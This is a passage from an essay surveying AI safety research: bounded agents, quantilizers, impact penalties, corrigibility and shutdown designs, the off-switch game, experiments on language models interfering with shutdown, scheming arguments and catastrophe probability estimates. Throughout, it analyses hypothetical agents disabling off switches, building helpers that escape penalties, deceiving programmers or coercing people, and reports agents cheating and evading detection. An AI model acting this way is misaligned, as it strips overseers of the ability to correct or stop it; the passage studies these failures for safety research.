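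Yudkowsky was right that software often acts without asking. But his main point was that a safe tool would be nearly as hard to specify as a safe agent. The spread of agents is weak evidence either way, because companies chose agents for their usefulness, not because they had tried and failed to build safe tools.

Recent events give some support to Karnofsky's claim that tools are safer. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes incidents in 2026 in which agents cheated on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and worked together towards goals that nobody had set. A program that only displayed its plans could not have done most of this. The comparison is a little unfair to agents, because their misbehaviour leaves traces that investigators can find, while a tool's slanted answer may go unnoticed. Even if tools are much safer, they protect people only where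 people are willing to use them. Those who insist on agents need some other protection, such as limits on the agent's goals from the start.

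## Agents designed to want less or to accept shutdown

The simplest way to limit an agent's goal is to set a target number. Instead of asking a machine for as many paperclips as possible, its owner could ask for exactly one million, with a utility of 1 for reaching that number and 0 for anything else. Bostrom pointed out that this doesn't help much, because the machine can never be completely certain of its count. If it is 99.99% sure, its expected utility is 0.9999, and a recount that makes it 99.999% sure adds 0.00009. A maximiser with no other goal acts on any gain, however small, so it keeps recounting and uses the planet's metal to build better cameras and larger computers for checking.

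Most work on limited agents uses thought experiments to find faults in a design without having to build it. Someone proposes a design, someone else finds a case in which it would do harm, and a later version changes the feature responsible.

### Settling for enough

The million-paperclip machine still maximises the probability that its count is right. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan it considers good enough. In an example from Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a satisficer has a target of nine expected paperclips. Once it is 90% sure that it has built ten, it has met the target and doesn't need to recount.

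Armstrong objects that nothing in the design stops a satisficer from turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser with the same utility function would do at least as well, so if the satisficer can reach its target by a complicated plan, it can also reach it by becoming a maximiser and letting the maximiser do the planning. For a program that can edit its own code, this may be the easiest option.

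One reader gave the example of Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, who appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9) ÷ 2 = 8.5. A maximiser would turn down the nine and expect (8 + 10) ÷ 2 = 9. Sally can therefore meet her target only by rewriting herself before the toss.

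If a satisficer can meet its target without changing, Armstrong's argument shows only that it might become a maximiser. Remaining a satisficer would be equally acceptable, and the design doesn't determine which option it takes. A designer could add a rule for choosing among acceptable plans, but most of the safety would then come from that rule.

Other repairs have problems too. If the agent must also keep its expected utility above the target in future, it can blind itself once it reaches the target, so that no later evidence can lower its estimate. If paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing, the agent will turn down gambles such as a tiny chance of an astronomical number of paperclips. But it is then a maximiser with a capped utility function, so it will again keep counting its paperclips to become more certain that it has nine.

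### Picking from the best one per cent

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more exact way to limit how hard an AI optimises. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her "quantilizer", which starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what a human would probably do. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent. To make money on the stock market, for example, it might consider a million plans that a human trader could come up with, keep the 10,000 that look most profitable and pick one of those at random. A maximiser would search for the most profitable plan of all, which might cause a crash.

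The random choice limits the chance of disaster. Suppose trusted behaviour leads to disaster with a probability of one in a million, so that on average one plan in the million is disastrous. The worst case is that this plan looks very profitable and makes the shortlist. It is then one of 10,000 plans, so the quantilizer picks it with a probability of one in 10,000. In general, if q is the fraction of the distribution that the quantilizer keeps:

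P(disaster with the quantilizer) ≤ P(disaster with trusted behaviour) ÷ q = 0.000001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0001

The designer doesn't need to know which plans are disastrous or why. The bound also deals with Armstrong's objection. If trusted people would switch on a maximiser once in a billion decisions, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% would do so at most once in ten million.

The guarantee gets weaker as the quantilizer gets more selective. If it keeps only the best millionth of the distribution, the bound rises to 1, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee also weakens with repetition, which MIRI lists as a known problem. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the trusted humans in the example would have about a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but the quantilizer's chance could reach 63%. Nobody has a distribution of human behaviour for tasks that no human can do, which are the tasks people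 would most want a superintelligence for.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea on three simulated tasks with flawed scoring. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise its score fell over. The quantilizers, which imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. But imitating all the demonstrations worked somewhat better still on two of them, including a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey attributes some of the gap between theory and practice to the quantilizers having only samples of the trusted behaviour and imitating them imperfectly.

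### Charging for side effects

A quantilizer avoids unusual actions, whereas an impact penalty discourages actions that change a lot. The difficulty is to define "a lot" without listing everything people care about. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), Alex Turner and colleagues give the agent some auxiliary goals and measure how much each action changes its ability to achieve them. Leaving out a rescaling step, the agent maximises

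R(a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

Here R(a) is the ordinary reward for action a, Qᵢ(a) is the most the agent could score on auxiliary goal i after taking that action, and λ scales the penalty.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 for fetching a parcel. The direct route breaks a vase, and a detour reduces the reward by 1. Breaking the vase would lower the robot's best possible score on one auxiliary goal from 8 to 3 and leave its best possible score on another at 6. With the penalty weight λ set to 1, the direct route has a net value of 10 − 5 = 5 and the detour has a net value of 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot takes the detour, even though it has no rule about vases. Turner and colleagues were surprised to find that randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to make agents behave conservatively in small simulated worlds.

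The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so it discourages the agent from seizing resources. It can also discourage resistance to shutdown. If a person is about to switch the robot off, doing nothing leaves it with a score of 0 on both auxiliary goals. Disabling the switch leaves it with 8 and 6, a change of 14, which is more than the parcel is worth. With λ at 0.5, however, the penalty is only 7 and the robot disables the switch. It would still go round the vase, so a designer who tuned λ only on vases would not notice the problem.

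*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ while the system runs, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee is useful for mishaps that people can observe and survive, but much less useful for a catastrophe, where even one occurrence would be too many.

Armstrong described a failure that no value of λ prevents. The penalty covers only what the robot itself can do, so the robot might build a powerful helper to pursue its main goal. If the helper obeyed the robot, the robot's auxiliary scores would rise sharply and increase the penalty. The robot would therefore build a helper that doesn't obey it and that keeps its auxiliary scores at exactly 8 and 6. The penalty would then be zero and would not limit what the helper does.

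### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

If people can't be sure of limiting what an agent does, they will at least want to be able to stop it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it or turn it off. It also must not deceive its programmers, should repair broken safety measures or report the damage, and must preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems.

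Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing an agent for deception and for blocking its shutdown button isn't enough, because the agent would still have a reason to mislead people and would look for ways that don't count as deception under the programmers' definition. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They wanted an agent with no reason to mislead people, and studied a very simple case in which the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has one utility function, which may be flawed, for its work and another that rewards it for shutting down after the programmers press the button.

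If the two rewards differ in size, the agent has a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose it expects 10 from its work and there is a 50% chance that somebody presses the button. If shutting down is worth 2, the agent expects 6 overall, so it would give up 1 to trick the programmers into leaving the button alone, since it would then get 9. If shutting down is worth 20, it has a reason to get somebody to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

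*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the final goal of shutting itself down. If such an AI found a way to escape human control, it would use it to shut itself down. Until then, people could keep the shutdown button out of its reach and offer to press it in return for work. One objection is that the AI might find it quicker to threaten people into pressing the button. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) add in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that such an AI might do serious harm to make sure nobody could ever turn it back on.

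Soares and colleagues examined a way to make the agent indifferent instead, based on an earlier idea of Armstrong's. On shutdown, the agent receives a correction that makes its expected utility exactly what it would have been if nobody had pressed the button:

- Button not pressed: U = U(work)
- Button pressed: U = U(shutdown) + f(a)
- f(a) = E[U(work) | not pressed, a] − E[U(shutdown) | pressed, a]

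Here a is the agent's first action, and its expected utility is now E[U(work) | not pressed, a], whatever the chance of a press. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and it won't give up any of its work to make a press more or less likely.

The design still fails in two ways, one of which concerns the machines the agent builds. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy construction machinery, and making the machinery respond to the shutdown button would take 0.01 units of work. The agent leaves this feature out because, until someone presses the button, it behaves exactly like an agent certain that nobody ever will.

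In the other failure, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, which raises the expected utility given no press to 10, so the agent builds the arm. The arm is harmless, but an agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after any bad news so that people would press it.

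Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might fix the problem with the coin. They considered the construction problem harder, because an agent can't behave exactly as if nobody will press the button and also prepare for a press. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents a revised agent and proves that it is corrigible in a broad range of model universes that meet certain conditions, including one about the agent's ability to leave its own utility function intact.

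### The off-switch game

Russell's uncertain robot accepts being switched off without compensation because it treats a person's decision as evidence of what that person wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues modelled it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The robot wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act straight away, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

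Let the action be worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the human always judges correctly, the robot's options are worth:

- acting straight away: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. If the human instead makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

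0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This falls below 2 when e is greater than 0.4, so the robot stops deferring once the human errs more than 40% of the time.

When the stakes are equal on both sides, a robot that would otherwise act defers to a human only if the human is wrong less often than the robot would be. The robot's chance of being wrong is the probability that the action is bad, so a robot that has learned enough to be 99% sure the action is good will overrule anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. That may be the right decision if the robot's confidence is justified, but people most need an off switch when the robot is confident and wrong.

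*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. A robot with private information may then avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational, because the human might switch it off without knowing something that only the robot knows.

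In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks that reasoning like the uncertain robot's makes the shutdown problem look less frightening. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something foul than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI that would rather keep running might still stop when asked, because an urgent request is evidence that continuing would be disastrous. Thorstad grants that an AI won't always do what people want, but thinks this is very different from an AI causing an existential catastrophe after people have emphatically warned it not to.

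The argument works for an AI that cares about what people want. Soares and colleagues describe an AI whose programmers instead tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It is unsure how to do this, so it studies whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. It would learn from a complaint only which drug to use. Uncertainty helps only if the right goal is among the possibilities the agent considers, which is why Thornley and colleagues object that this approach seems to require solving the alignment problem first.

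### No preference about when to stop

Elliott Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if the agent has the wrong goals. Soares and colleagues, Thornley and others had proved that agents meeting conditions that seem fairly innocuous often have reason to cause or prevent their own shutdown. One of those conditions is completeness, which a person torn between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album violates. Thornley proposed training agents to violate it too, by giving them a gap in their preferences between outcomes in which they operate for different lengths of time.

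Under this proposal, an agent can have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Preferences are defined by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

The training takes place in small grid worlds. In one of them, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before it shuts down, or press a button that delays shutdown and gives it time to reach a coin worth 4. It plays the same world many times and can't remember its earlier choices. For collecting a coin in round i, it receives

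λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coin collected, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose. Dividing by m removes the advantage of a longer run, since 2/2 and 4/4 are both 1. In the rest of the formula, n is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a constant below 1 (a different λ from the one in the impact penalty). With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, the reward for the first run is 1. In the second run, the reward is 0.95 for repeating the same length and 1.05 for switching. An agent with no memory can't alternate on purpose, so its best policy is to choose the length at random and collect the best coin available.

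An agent that chose at random between resisting and accepting shutdown would be useless. In practice, though, an agent can rarely choose exactly how long it will run, and its actions only change the probabilities. Thornley (2025) proves in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that the gap in preferences, together with some other conditions, makes an agent neutral, which means roughly that it never gives something up to change the likely time of shutdown.

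One test question for language models shows the difference between a neutral agent and a maximiser. A model has to draft a speech for a mayor, and the draft would score 4 if the model is shut down early and 9 if it is shut down late. The chance of an early shutdown is 60%. The model can spend effort to reduce that chance to 30%, but the draft would then score 3 after an early shutdown and 8 after a late one.

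- leaving the chances alone: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0
- changing them: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5

An agent that maximises its expected score changes the chances, but a neutral agent leaves them alone because it compares the drafts separately for each shutdown time and finds that 4 beats 3 and 9 beats 8.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks and language models this way. In new grid worlds, the networks chose fairly randomly between run lengths. They also collected 11% to 18% more of the coins available for the length they chose than conventionally trained networks did, possibly because choosing randomly kept them from memorising the training worlds.

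The researchers' later paper, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports results for two small language models on 500 questions like the one about the mayor. The models had been trained only on questions without probabilities.

| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of interfering with shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
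| Questions where interfering was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The models clearly learnt something more general than their training task. But in theory a neutral agent never interferes, and a model that samples its answers would still do so about 23% of the time. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved the work at every length, which neutrality doesn't require. The tests were multiple-choice questions about imaginary tasks, so a model gained nothing real by staying on.

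Thorstad's main objection is that Thornley's design makes agents perform worse. If pressing the delay button gives an agent time to collect a thousand coins instead of one, a conventionally trained agent presses it every time, but Thornley's presses it only half the time. When shutdown is uncertain, the agent needn't choose at random, but it would still refuse to spend a dollar of its budget on the server time needed to finish a valuable job. Its owner could pay the dollar instead, but only if someone was monitoring the job. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, and Cullen and colleagues plan to test this.

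The case for accepting this drawback is stronger if the agent is likely to have bad goals and resist shutdown, though Thorstad thinks existing arguments don't establish that it is. The case is also stronger if neutrality is easier to instil than good values. Thornley expects it to be, since a trainer can easily measure how long an agent runs but not whether its values are good. That is plausible, but nobody has yet compared how well neutrality and good values carry over to new situations. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with the uncertainty of the off-switch game, so designers may be able to use both.

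### Learning from designs that fail

A good counterexample usually refutes more than one design. The construction machinery is a problem for any agent that behaves as if nobody will ever press its button. Making an agent believe that shutdown is impossible involves no compensation and looks quite different from indifference, but we can predict without trying it that such an agent would also build machinery that ignores the button.

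A counterexample applies only to designs with the feature it exploits, so a run of failures is only weak evidence that no safe design exists. Soares and colleagues suspected that their whole framework of combined utility functions might be unsuited to the problem. A theorem is more useful to a designer than a single failure because its assumptions are explicit and the designer can try dropping each one, as Thornley did with completeness.

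Failures also provide test cases. A satisficer can create a maximiser, an agent with an impact penalty can build a helper that the penalty doesn't cover, and an indifferent agent can build machinery without a working shutdown button. In each case the limit applies to the agent but not to what it makes, so anyone with a new design should probably check for this problem first. Quantilizers do fairly well on this test, provided the people they imitate rarely build dangerous machines. No experiment has yet tested Thornley's proposal in this way. Its central condition concerns how long the agent itself runs, and neither the grid worlds nor the questions about mayors let an agent build a successor that would keep working after the agent shut down.

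## From a possible catastrophe to a probable one

The failures of imagined designs support conditional claims, and a forecast also requires an estimate of how likely the conditions are. An obstacle arises even before estimating probabilities, because most of the mathematical models in this debate include no human population that could go extinct.

### What a model of extinction needs

Kovarik and colleagues start from Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a government ranks schools by exam results, teachers may stop teaching whatever isn't on the exam. The "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is the hypothesis that pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would lead to human extinction. Kovarik and colleagues ask what a model would have to include to help determine whether this hypothesis is true, but take no position on it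 themselves.

They explain their method with an example. Alice has pointed a rocket straight at the Moon, and Bob objects that the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. An inaccurate model can still help settle this, but it has to include the rocket's direction, the length of the journey and the Moon's motion. Adding detail about fuel won't help if the Moon stands still in the model. A model with a moving Moon can also fail, less obviously, if it leaves out the Moon's width.

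The argument for extinction that they examine has four premises. People will specify goals imperfectly, because it is hard to define "happiness" or "being alive" in physical terms. An agent with an imperfect goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource. Enough disruption would kill everybody. Restrictions on the agent will fail if it is powerful enough. Each premise leads to a condition on the model:

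- The things people care about can't be basic parts of the model. If the agent has one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm", the model leaves out the difficulty of telling them apart.
- The agent must be able to change or dismantle almost everything. Many virtual worlds fail here because most of their scenery is inert.
- Some outcome must represent human extinction. A boat-racing game in which the boat can crash, presumably killing its captain, doesn't qualify.
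- It must be possible for restrictions on the agent to fail.

Whoever builds the model must also have tried to make it reasonably accurate. The rules of chess are a good model of the game but a poor one of a war between medieval kingdoms. For a rigorous argument, experts must also be able to find a strategy for each goal and prove that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for simple decision processes and some kinds of poker.

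That last requirement conflicts with the others. A model with 20 objects, each either intact or dismantled, has about a million possible states. With 300 objects it has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a realistic model of one person would need far more than 300 parts. If "alive" isn't a basic part of the model, someone also has to work out which arrangements of parts contain living people. And if restrictions can fail, nobody can treat them as fixed rules when predicting what the agent will do.

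The small models in earlier sections can be solved because they leave these things out. In the coffee robot model, switching off a person is a basic action, and the four-state world has no people.

Kovarik and colleagues conclude that a rigorous theoretical test of the hypothesis might be extremely difficult, while an experimental test might involve building ever more powerful AI, which is what people are worried about. Current scientific methods might therefore be unable to show whether the risk is real.

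I think this is too pessimistic about theory, because proof is a very high standard. Engineers rely on simulations of bridges and storms without proving that anything is optimal, and Kovarik and colleagues accept that a model that fails only this requirement could still be useful for experiments. They also suggest splitting the question into parts that simpler models can handle, but someone then has to recombine the parts and judge how likely each one is. Even a proof of the hypothesis wouldn't remove that task, because the hypothesis concerns goals pursued to the extreme and doesn't specify how far a real machine could pursue its goals before people were in danger.

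### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to combine the parts in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The report splits the route to disaster by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The running total at each premise is the product of the probabilities up to that point.

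| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands what power is good for | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
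| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Thought experiments bear mostly on the third, fourth and fifth rows, but Carlsmith's reasons for the figures there mostly concern engineers and institutions. Ordinary testing should reveal many problems before release, and a system would need fairly specific incentives to hide its problems from testers. In the fourth row, Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings but doubts that every developer will heed them. The fifth row is far from certain because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused.

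Carlsmith asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". The probability of catastrophe ranges from about 1% to about 40%, depending on whether the estimates for the premises are low or high, and Carlsmith's own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on mood. Carlsmith also acknowledges that such specific pictures of the future are usually wrong, and that most of the people consulted in discussions of the subject were already worried about it.

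In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. Small increases in the premises' probabilities are enough to double the result, such as raising each 65% to 74%, the 80% to 91% and each 40% to 46%. Alternatively, we can treat the first two premises as settled, which is fairly reasonable now that companies compete to sell capable agents. The other four premises then give 9.9% with their probabilities unchanged.

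Carlsmith later wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. The estimate has no deadline or list of premises, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figures.

### Long chains and missing routes

One complaint about this method is that a long enough chain makes almost anything look unlikely. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination in 2016 and gave each a 50% chance, or about 2% overall. Once Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning gave him a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5), but prediction markets put it at 74%. According to Arbital, a low probability at the outset may have been reasonable. The likelier mistake was to keep the last two stages at 50% after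 he had passed the other four.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Before the race, the candidate has a 50% chance of passing any one stage, and multiplying six of these chances gives about 1.6%. The actual chance of passing all six is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or about 27%. After four successes, the candidate is almost certainly strong and has about an 81% chance of passing the other two.

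The opposite mistake is also common. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (Van Gelder, 2016) discusses people's alleged failure to multiply probabilities when events are independent. A burglar with a 90% chance of opening each of ten unrelated locks has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of opening them all. Whether a long chain of steps is misleading depends on whether the steps have a common cause.

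Nate Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, suspects that Carlsmith's 5% estimate comes mostly from dividing the argument into steps. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's report also has a three-step version, but it also gives about 5%, because Carlsmith deliberately kept the two consistent.

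Soares's own numbers help test this suspicion. They give a 77% chance of catastrophe on the three-step version and about 69% on the six-step version. Using six steps instead of three lowered the answer by only eight points, whereas Soares and Carlsmith are more than 70 points apart, so most of their disagreement must be about AI and the people building it.

Carlsmith replied in the same exchange that some claims do have many parts, such as a prediction that somebody will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. An argument can account for a hidden common cause by stating it as a premise. One candidate is that societies are generally incompetent at handling danger, which would make several steps more likely at once. But the difficulty of aligning an AI probably has little to do with the year in which people first build it, so the steps don't all depend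 on a single cause.

Another complaint is that the chain leaves out other routes to disaster. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which all six premises must hold, with a later one by Soares in which any of several conditions is enough. Carlsmith accepts that 5% is a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for other cases, such as somebody releasing a dangerous system by accident or building one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thinks this is too little, since an estimate near 5% means about 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070.

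Adding routes to disaster is no more reliable than adding steps, however. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each make disaster 65% likely, and an imaginative author can always add more. The estimate also leaves out disasters caused by deliberate misuse of an obedient AI, so it was never meant to cover every danger from the technology.

Soares's best suggestion is to write out survival as a chain of conditions too. Perhaps humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research community that takes the problem seriously. Someone who wanted to seem moderate might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objects that people might survive even if some of these conditions aren't met. If they would have an even chance in that case, the overall chance of survival rises to about 61%. The estimate depends heavily on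 which conditions are necessary, and a person who has written only one of the two chains is unlikely to notice this.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also start from survival, but they look for conditions that would each be enough. Disaster requires AI to become extremely powerful and then to destroy humanity. Humanity survives if any of the following happens:

- *Technical plateau*: scientists never work out how to build such powerful AI.
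- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research.
- *Alignment*: powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying people.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has destructive goals.

They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, stopping at the first head, in which case humanity survives. The chance of disaster is the chance of four tails. Their sample estimates show how widely people can disagree. The top four rows give the chance that each story succeeds if the ones above it have failed.

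| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Disaster | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

These figures cover a few thousand years, so they aren't comparable with Carlsmith's estimate for 2070. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reject the strong optimist's column because each story faces a serious difficulty. Technical progress is fast and well funded. A ban needs agreement among countries that each have an interest in breaking it. AI systems may compete with people for resources, and oversight has to become more reliable as the systems become more powerful. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of one plateau or the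 other can put the risk of disaster below 5% only if they are more than 90% confident that alignment or oversight will work.

This is a good question to put to anyone who dismisses the risk without explaining how people will survive. But the format tends to produce low answers, for the same reason Carlsmith's does. A moderate who added a fifth story at 50% would halve the risk from 6.25% to about 3%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention some possibilities their list leaves out, such as a stable conflict between several hostile AIs, but think that allowing for these wouldn't vindicate the strong optimist.

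One story can also make another less likely. In one scenario, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Without that disaster, nobody bans the research, and a later AI gets past the safety system and destroys humanity. An estimate for oversight has to allow for its effect on the chance of a ban, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so except by guessing.

### Counting possible goals

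Some people have tried to count possible goals rather than guess whether an AI will be aligned. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of the argument. A superintelligent AI will end up with one of a vast number of possible goals, and very few of them are compatible with human survival. Unless there is good reason to think that training selects one of those few, the AI will probably have one of the others. The power-seeking theorems also count goals, but this argument is about which goals an AI would have, not which means would serve them.

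A narrower version concerns deceptive alignment, also called scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training to protect a hidden goal. Almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas an AI that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. On this view, there are "more" possible schemers, so training will probably produce one.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked this argument in 2024 by using the same reasoning to reach a false conclusion. Their example is a neural network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible questions, each with 19,999 possible answers, and the network is trained on only 992 of them. An astronomical number of functions answer those 992 questions correctly and get nearly all the rest wrong, while only one adds correctly every time. The counting argument therefore implies that the network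 will almost certainly fail on new questions, but networks trained this way learn to answer them.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no known reason to favour one. Those probabilities depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. If the only two are "it happens" and "it doesn't", any event gets a 50% chance. Alex Turner, who worked on the power-seeking theorems, quotes their argument in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* and agrees that counting provides "~0 evidence" of scheming. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments to the creationist argument that functioning proteins are too rare among possible ones to have arisen by chance.

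Defenders have several replies. One is that Belrose and Pope should have counted the ways to set up a network rather than the functions it could learn. Many more set-ups may make a network add than make it store one particular list of arbitrary answers, so counting set-ups might correctly predict that networks learn to add. This could rescue counting in principle, but it would require knowing how many set-ups produce a schemer, which nobody has worked out.

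Carlsmith prefers the looser argument that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves some weight. If Bob ate out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others, it is sensible to consider that he ate at a Chinese one, even though he didn't choose at random. I find this persuasive as a reason to investigate, but it gives no particular probability, because the number of restaurants hardly matters if Bob dislikes Chinese food.

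Belrose replies to critics that anyone who rejects the principle of indifference has already rejected the counting argument, and that a negligible amount of evidence can fairly be called "no evidence."

The comparison with proteins is weaker than the one with addition. Natural selection removes proteins that don't work, but a schemer works perfectly well in training, so training has no direct reason to remove it. A network that had merely memorised the 992 answers would also do perfectly well in training, but training tends not to produce one. The comparison with addition is still limited, because new sums are very similar to old ones, while people fear that schemers will behave differently in a situation unlike any in training.

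Belrose and Pope also put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of the counting argument leaves that probability open, so their estimate needs evidence about what training favours, and they offer some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that nobody is checking. This argument is reasonable, but it can hardly support a figure as low as one in a thousand.

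### Probabilities and policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of earlier ones, and an astronomer can calculate the path of an asteroid from the laws of motion. Forecasters of extinction by AI have neither a record of similar events nor an established theory, so they rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

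The estimates above support their complaint. Carlsmith's method can produce a risk of 1% or 40%, and the estimates based on survival stories range from one in ten thousand to nearly two in three. So no government should adopt a rule that depends on whether the risk is 5% or 10%.

But the risk could still be high even if estimates of it are unreliable. If nobody knows the probability, a policy should do reasonably well whether the risk turns out to be low or high. A government that requires only that its policies be worthwhile at negligible risk is in effect assuming that the risk is at the low end of the range. Some measures, such as requiring companies to report serious accidents, are probably worthwhile at either end. A halt to the most advanced research might be well worth it if the risk were 20%, but would sacrifice too much if the risk were tiny. Decisions like that require at least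 a rough judgement of the probability.

Carlsmith makes a more modest case for using numbers, which is that "significant risk" can mean almost anything, while a number for each premise lets two people see where they disagree. For instance, Soares and Carlsmith could tell from their numbers that they disagreed far more about whether the systems would be safe than about when the systems would arrive.

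### Tiny chances of huge losses

A common suspicion is that arguments about existential risk depend entirely on the size of the loss. The thought experiment behind this suspicion is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named in 2007 and Bostrom later wrote up as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return twice the money the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger suggests that there must be at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that he is honest, and offers 2,000 times the money. The expected return is then at least twice what is in the wallet.

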